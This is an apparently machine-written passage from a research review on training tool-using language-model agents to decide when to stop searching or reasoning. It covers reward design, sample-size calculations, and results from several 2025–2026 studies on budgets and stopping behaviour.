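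The shuffled version is included because training can change a model even when the reward carries no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines a random reward as one that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the question or answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while training on correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

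Researchers disagree about the reason. The training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the test problems before. The starting model matters in any case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 were trained on the same runs and random rewards but changed in different ways. These results concern reasoning without tools, but a search agent's runs could also get shorter for reasons unrelated to the benefit signal.

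To build the shuffled version, the program would measure the benefit of every step and then swap these values between runs of different questions at the same step number. The swap keeps the average benefit at each step number the same, so the model can learn which step number is usually best for stopping, but not which evidence makes another step worthwhile. Adjusting the shuffled version's per-step penalty until its runs are as long on average as those of the first version would rule out run length as an explanation.

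The program would also have to swap the reward for stopping, because that reward includes the real outcome, which would otherwise reveal when stopping had been right. The model would still need a reward for correct answers, so the program could score each answer only against other answers written from the same history. This would train the content of the answer without affecting the decision to stop.

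### Running the test

At test time, the harness would enforce only a high, unannounced cap, perhaps 100 steps, and the experimenters would report how many runs reached it. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, found that 79 of 102 published agent-safety evaluations counted running out of budget simply as failure. Scoring runs that way groups agents that stopped with a wrong answer with agents that had not stopped when they hit the cap, and this experiment needs to separate them.

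Statisticians call a run censored if observation ends before the event of interest. A run cut off at step 100 shows only that the agent had not stopped by then. Suppose 60 of 100 runs end by themselves after 10 steps and 40 reach the cap. Averaging only the first group gives 10 steps, and treating the cap as a stop gives 46. Neither is the agent's typical stopping point. It is better to report, at each step, how many of the runs still going then stopped:

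stopping rate at step t = runs that stop at t / runs still going at t

Bouke notes that such rates hold only for the budget used in the measurement, since an agent that knows its budget may behave differently under another. An evaluation should therefore state whether the agent knew its limit. Even if none of 300 independent runs reaches the cap, the true rate could still be about 1%, so a working system should keep its cap.

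To test how each model reacts to evidence at a fixed step, the experimenters would give the models identical histories, because in complete runs the models will have searched for different things by then. They would take a recorded run after five results and replace the results to create the three versions in the earlier table: nothing useful, one fact found and both facts found. Each trained model would read all three versions and choose its next action after each one.

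A value-sensitive model should tend to answer in the first case, search in the second and answer in the third. A model acting from habit would do the same thing in all three. A rule that counts useless results may give the right action in the first case, but it would not trigger an answer in the third if the useful results interrupted the count. A more elaborate fixed rule could match all three, but changing the penalty per search would distinguish it from a value-sensitive model. At a penalty of 0.25 no search in the table is worth making, and at 0.005 they all are.

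The chances of success in that table will differ between models. One may know the answer from memory, and another may be bad at using a fact it has found. The experimenters would have to measure these chances for each trained model, using answer-now branches and copies of the run that continue. Otherwise they might count a correct decision to stop as a mistake because a different model would have needed another search.

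### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose a model answers in 10% of histories of one kind and 20% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% error rate, an experiment needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

or about 200 independent decisions of each kind. Decisions on the same question aren't independent. If each question supplies four decisions with a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many, or about 490 decisions from some 120 questions. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate their intervals.

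Showing that the reward caused the difference requires more data, because the difference between the two kinds of history has to be compared across two models. Suppose the model trained on the net reward answers in 10% of one kind of history and 20% of the other, while the shuffled version answers in 10% of both. The sample-size formula adds four variances instead of two, so each of the four groups needs about 340 decisions.

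Each reward needs more than one training run, no matter how many decisions are measured, because different random starts can lead to opposite behavior, as they did with the probe that Ni and colleagues trained directly. A single unlucky start could make a good reward look useless, and a lucky one could make a useless reward look good. Using three starts for each of the five versions would take fifteen training runs. Three starts are still few for a formal comparison between rewards, but they would reveal instability as large as Ni and colleagues found.

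## What have experiments on trained agents found?

Several groups have trained language models to take fewer steps or to keep to a budget. Whether these models learned to stop on their own depends on what ended their runs and what affected when they stopped.

### A search agent for any budget

Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train AnySearch, a search agent whose prompt sets the maximum number of searches. During the first 100 updates, this budget falls from five searches to one. At every turn, a counter shows how many searches the model has used and how many remain, and the prompt includes an instruction to consider whether another search is worthwhile. For the remaining 400 updates, the prompt gives only the total budget, without the counter or that instruction. The program draws budgets at random but favours those where the model is least accurate, so a budget of one soon makes up about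 30% of draws and a budget of five about 12%.

Each complete run earns a single reward:

0.5 × correct + 0.15 × valid format + 0.05 × length term + 0.3 × g × E

The length term is zero for responses of up to 2,048 tokens and negative for longer ones, and g is the share of correct runs in the group of five. E rewards efficiency. It is zero for a wrong answer, and for a correct one it is

E = (B − n)/B × [1 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)]

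where B is the budget, n is the number of searches in this run, and n_min and n_max are the fewest and the most searches in any correct run of the group. (If these are equal, the second factor is 1.)

Suppose that, with a budget of five, four of the five runs are correct, after 1, 2, 3 and 5 searches. The efficiency term in their rewards is 0.192, 0.108, 0.048 and 0, respectively. A second search therefore lowers the reward by 0.084 and a third by 0.060, while the fourth and fifth together lower it by only 0.048. The size of the reduction depends on the budget, how many runs succeeded and what the other runs did. The efficiency term doesn't penalize searches in a wrong run, so it gives the agent no reason to abandon a hopeless question.

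With five searches allowed, AnySearch built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged an exact-match score of 0.431 on seven question-answering benchmarks. The best competing method, StepSearch, scored 0.403. AnySearch led by 0.024 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The five-search limit can't have ended most of these runs. On HotpotQA, the Llama version answered 40.2% of questions correctly and got 0.378 correct answers per search, so it averaged 1.06 searches per question. At that average, at most 21% of runs can have used all five searches. *Search-R1* averaged 1.54 searches per question and answered 36.4% correctly.

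Sun and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the efficiency reward, using Qwen3-4B on the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark. The last column is again calculated from their accuracy and productivity figures.

| Efficiency reward | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 37.5% | 1.10 |
| Same weight on every question | 35.4% | 1.08 |
| Without the comparison with other runs | 35.9% | 1.22 |
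| Without the share of budget saved | 35.2% | 1.29 |
| None | 34.8% | 1.54 |

The second row supports using a smaller penalty on hard questions, as Tang and colleagues did with SAAS. Applying the full penalty to every question lowered accuracy by two points and barely reduced the number of searches. The reason the agent with no efficiency reward was the least accurate is less clear. Extra passages may have distracted it, or the difference may be partly due to chance in training.

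Sun and colleagues compared the first and last rows question by question to check whether the reward made the agent stop too early. The full version missed 77 questions that the other agent answered correctly, and it still had searches left on 41 of those. It correctly answered 417 that the other agent missed. They conclude that harmful early stopping is rare. However, this count leaves out any question that both agents got wrong but one more search would have solved. Finding those questions would require continuing copies of the run past the point where the agent stopped.

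### What the agent internalised

Sun and colleagues describe budget-aware search as internalised because the agent no longer needs the counter, and they offer three arguments for this.

One experiment on HotpotQA varied when the agent had the counter. An agent that had it throughout training did worse when it was removed at test time, especially with small budgets. An agent that never had it did worst among the trained versions. The two-phase agent did best, and restoring the counter at test time didn't help it. This is good evidence that the first phase is useful and that the second removes the agent's dependence on the counter. But the counter only summarises what the model can work out from the prompt and its own transcript, so doing without it is a different skill from judging the value of a search.

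Sun and colleagues also argue that the agent works with budgets of six to eight searches, although it was trained with budgets of at most five. On the Bamboogle benchmark, the Qwen2.5-7B version's accuracy rose from about 0.40 with five searches to about 0.42 with eight, a gain of two or three correct answers out of 125 questions. They report that accuracy also kept rising for the other two models, on larger benchmarks.

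The third argument comes from individual runs. One question was when the people who captured Malakoff, a fort in the Crimean War, first came to the region around Philipsburg. The French captured the fort, and they had settled on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin by 1625. With a budget of six, *Search-R1* stopped after two searches and answered 1631, the year the Dutch founded Philipsburg. AnySearch rejected that date and found the right one with its third search. It then made a fourth search to check the timeline "once more", which may have been as unnecessary as the last search on the perfume question.

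In all these tests, the prompt still states the total budget and the harness enforces it. The reward also penalizes each search less when the budget is larger. For the correct run with the fewest searches, the penalty per search is 0.3 × g / B, where g is the fraction of the group that is correct and B is the budget. If 80% of the group is correct, the penalty is 0.12 with a budget of two and 0.048 with a budget of five. Training therefore rewards an agent for searching more when the prompt allows more, whether or not it can judge the benefit of the next search.

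An agent that simply works to a deadline would also search more. Sun and colleagues neither varied a stated search cost nor removed the budget from the prompt, so their tests can't distinguish such an agent from one that weighs costs and benefits. Their reward also gives every search in a run the same credit, so the results provide little evidence about rewarding steps individually.

### Two student projects on stated budgets

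Two small projects from the Stanford course CS224R tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to follow a budget. Both used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

In *Budget-Conditioned Tool Use for Countdown Reasoning*, De Donno gave a model with 0.5 billion parameters a Python interpreter and stated a limit K on the number of calls. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, and each call beyond K subtracted 0.8. De Donno first trained the model on examples of trial-and-error search so that it would use the interpreter at all, then compared several ways of teaching it to stay within the limit.

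| Training method | Average calls when the prompt allows 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|
| Penalty for calls beyond K | 0 at every K |
| Harness enforces K during training | About 1.8 at every K, under a loose cap |
| Bonus for useful calls within K | About 1 at every K |
| Imitating examples with the right number of calls | 0 / 1.00 / 1.89 / 2.67 |

A simple calculation shows how the penalty can lead the model to give up the tool. If the model makes three calls whatever the prompt says, and the limit K is drawn evenly from 0 to 3, it exceeds the limit by 1.5 calls on average. It then loses an average of 1.2 in reward, more than it gains from a correct answer. Never calling the tool avoids the whole penalty. Making exactly K calls would also avoid it and keep some of the tool's benefit, but the model has to start varying its calls with K before training can reinforce that.

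Never calling the interpreter may be close to the best policy for these puzzles, since a version trained without any tool solved about 48% of them, as many as the best version with the interpreter.

The imitation-trained model followed the number in the prompt but solved fewer puzzles than a model De Donno trained without a budget and then cut off.

| Call limit | Taught by imitation | Enforced by the harness |
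|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 37.6% |

The imitation-trained model did worse with one call allowed than with none. Its examples had taught it to commit to a guess after a failed attempt. It also made fewer than three calls when the prompt allowed four or five, so it hadn't learned a general rule. The test used only 50 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each.

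In *Interoception*, Singh studied thinking time instead of tool calls. A 4-billion-parameter model reasoned in short blocks, and after each block the program reported how many simulated seconds had passed and how many remained. The program never enforced this time budget. Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the budget and when the model answered, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

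| Reward | Accuracy | Correlation with budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | +0.79 |
| Correctness only | 55% | −0.01 |
| Correctness × timeliness | 41% | +0.16 |
| Correctness + 0.15 × timeliness | 50% | −0.06 |
| Correctness + 0.30 × timeliness | 17% | +0.90 |

Timeliness is 1 for an answer within the budget and falls as the answer gets later. The untrained model already paced itself, but it stopped doing so after training on correctness alone. The trained model took over four times the budget on average and gave no answer to 42% of the problems. The reward did not depend on timeliness, so this failure is due more to the reward than to reinforcement learning.

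Singh interprets the results as two separate outcomes, accuracy or pacing, with nothing in between. The last two rows suggest that training can also get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Under the reward used in the last row, that row's model, which paced itself, could score at most 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47. The model in the row above would have scored at least 0.50 under the same reward from its correct answers alone. Most settings were run only once, so the results don't show how often this happens.

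Singh also built a reward that penalized time in proportion to how often the group solved the problem, but the project produced no results with it.

### A cap that outlasts training

A limit can also affect a model's behaviour when the prompt doesn't mention it. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (*Budget Internalization*, 2026) trained three small reasoning models on mathematics with a cap on the length of each answer, then allowed much longer answers. The models used no tools, so the cap limited the length of their reasoning rather than the number of steps.

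Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4,000-token cap scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the untrained model on AIME competition problems when both could use up to 4,000 tokens. When both could use up to 64,000, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower and wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with about 27,000 for the untrained model. The same reversal occurred in all 18 main training runs, which covered three models, two caps per model and three random starts per cap.

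At test time these models end their own answers, which makes the stopping internalised. The stopping point follows a cap that no longer exists.

Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried different ways of scoring answers that the cap cut off. The table gives accuracy on AIME for Qwen3.5-4B with a training cap of 8,000 tokens.

| Treatment of cut-off answers in training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
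|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Score them as wrong | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Also penalise answers that come close to the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Leave them out of training | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Rescue them by making the model answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Leaving out cut-off answers doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining successes are still the short ones. Rescuing them solves it almost completely but also removes the benefit of training. The untrained model ran out of room on 95% of these problems at 8,000 tokens, so training probably taught it mostly to finish in time. A model doesn't have to learn that if its cut-off answers are always rescued.

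The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct answers that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, it scored 83.0% with 64,000 tokens. When they instead used longer answers, cut off at about 4,000 tokens and forced to a correct conclusion, it scored 40.4%. Both sets of examples were short, but only the second taught the model to break off unfinished reasoning. Liu and colleagues also use forced answers to label when to stop, which might carry a similar risk, although their method teaches a separate model when to stop asking questions.

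Zavidnyi and colleagues also removed the trained model's final answer and made it continue, up to four times. This did not improve its results on AIME with 64,000 tokens available, so the model has lost more than the habit of continuing. Simply telling a tool-using agent to keep searching may therefore not undo what a tight cap has taught it, though nobody has shown this for searches.

Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't always hurt its performance much. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained with an 8,000-token cap cut its average output from 38,320 tokens to 8,310, and its score fell by one percentage point with 64,000 tokens available. A per-step penalty would ideally shorten output on programming without the loss on mathematics, but a cap sets the same limit for both.

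Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several limits and telling the model which one applies. AnySearch does this with limits on the number of searches, and its accuracy didn't fall when the limit was higher than any used in training. But it used only about one search per question on HotpotQA, so its training limits probably cut off far fewer runs than in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments.

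### Telling the model the odds

Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, gives models the information they need to decide whether a step is worth its cost. Its prompt states the cost of each action, as the baseline prompts do, but also includes estimated probabilities, or priors, for the facts the model doesn't yet know.

On the task with boxes and one prize, Qwen3-8B followed the optimal policy in 94% of 100 cases when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. Without the probabilities, it did so in 23%, though no agent could reliably find the optimal policy in that setting. With the probabilities but reasoning switched off, it did so in only 20%. A small model can therefore work out when to stop if the problem is fully specified, but it needs to reason before acting.

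Real questions don't come with probabilities, so for a question-answering task with one optional retrieval, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected the stated confidence using data from other questions. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. Each question also had a discount γ between 0.10 and 0.65, and retrieving multiplied the reward by γ.

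| Policy | Share of questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model with costs stated | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with costs and priors stated | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Retrieval breaks even on average at γ = 0.226 / 0.578 = 0.39. A rule that retrieved only when γ was above this value would earn a reward of about 0.26, by a rough calculation that ignores differences between questions. Both versions of the model scored higher, so they also used what they knew about the particular question. The priors added another 0.010. The model does choose between stopping and continuing in this task, but Ding and colleagues' main results on it don't involve reinforcement learning.

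One experiment used reinforcement learning on a programming task in which the model has to read a data file whose format it doesn't know. The model can test one of three format settings or run code with its best guess. Each test and each run multiplies the final reward by its own discount factor. The file's name hints at the format, and a tiny separate model learned to estimate the probabilities of the possible formats from the name.

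| | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average reward by about 0.03, and providing priors raised it by about 0.01. However, regardless of how much each action reduced the reward, the agent trained without priors always ran a test before any code, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose each of three settings has a 67% chance of matching the best guess, so all three match 30% of the time, and each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. If running code multiplies it by 0.89, testing everything first earns 0.46 on average, while trying the code first and testing only if it fails earns 0.56. If running code multiplies it by 0.41, testing first is better, earning 0.21 rather than 0.18.

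The agent's first action didn't depend on the costs, even though the training reward reflected them, the prompt stated them, and they varied between tasks. The trained agent did adapt when the prompt included priors, so it probably had trouble estimating the benefit of a guess. This matches Ning and colleagues' finding that the benefit of a search matters more than its exact cost.

Of the trained language-model agents discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence of behaviour that changes with cost. But the estimate of benefit came from outside the model, and the agent adapted mainly by changing whether it tested or ran code first. It received its reward only at the end of the run.

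### When nobody sets a limit

None of these experiments shows how long an agent works when nobody mentions a budget. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, observed this in existing coding agents without training them further. Each agent had to write a program that plays a game, such as a dungeon game or StarCraft II, and could test it any number of times. The prompt gave no budget or deadline, although some sessions had an undisclosed time limit. Their analysis separates runs that the agents ended from runs that an outside limit cut off.

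They first checked whether the agent had seen evidence that its program solved the task. In the dungeon game, this meant a win rate of at least 95% in one of the agent's own tests. In 91% of the sessions with that game, the agent never got such a result. These sessions tended to end after an amount of text characteristic of the model, from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The count excludes old text that the system rereads from a cache.) For six of the seven models with data from several games, the median stopping points in different games were within 15% of each other.

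Sessions with the same model and game still differed in length by a factor of two or three. Agents that had seen their program succeed usually stopped earlier, after some further polishing. For seven of ten models, a rule that combined this evidence with the model's typical session length predicted when new sessions would stop better than typical length alone. Stopping therefore depended partly on evidence, but in sessions that hadn't succeeded, it depended far more on the model than on the game.

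Much of the work later in a session improved results only slightly. In the dungeon game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final performance within the first 25% to 40% of a session. In one session with the strategy game Civilization, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about 190 hours and made 50,000 tool calls before an outside limit stopped it. The resulting program won none of 16 test games, while programs from two other sessions with the same model won 12 and 16.

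OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the exception. All 14 times it chose to stop, it had already seen its program succeed, and it never stopped right after a failed test. In the dungeon game, its programs won 97.9% of test games at an estimated cost of $14.85 per session, compared with 84.8% and $72.80 for Claude Fable 5. But Astra solved its tasks so quickly that it may never have reached the point where a habit would have ended the session, and harder tasks would show whether it has such a habit.

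The study can't establish what caused these habits, because the companies haven't published enough about how they trained the models. Each company's models also ran in its own harness, which may account for some of the differences between companies. A learned habit like the one Zavidnyi and colleagues found could explain these habits, but the study offers no direct evidence for this.

### How close anyone has come to a direct test

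A direct test would take a language model that uses tools, reward each step for its measured benefit minus a price, and then check whether the model's own stops move with evidence and price. None of the experiments discussed here does all of this. The nearest ones each lack at least one part:

| Work | Reward for each step's benefit | Charge for steps | Missing for a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
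| Zhuang and colleagues, Lifted State Policy Optimization | Yes, as a fall in an error score | Yes, per revision | Tools, and a stop action in the final model |
| A²TGPO and CIGPO | Yes, as a rise in the correct answer's score | No | A price, so there is no break-even point |
| Srinivasan | No, except a flat bonus in one version | Yes, per step and per call | A language model |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Once per run, for correct answers | Credit for single steps, and a test without a stated budget |
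| Ding and colleagues | No | As a discount at the end | Credit for single steps |

A survey of a neighbouring field found a similar gap. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 works relevant to training teams of language-model agents and divided team coordination into five decisions, including when to stop. As of 4 May 2026, no method in the collection explicitly trained the stopping decision by reinforcement learning. The survey is selective and concerns teams, and later work may have filled the gap, so it can't establish that nobody has run a direct test on a single agent.

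Such a test wouldn't need an entirely new training method. A²TGPO already calculates a gain for each search, and a program could subtract a penalty from it. The gain would first have to be expressed as a change in the chance of success, so that a penalty of 0.05 means five percentage points.
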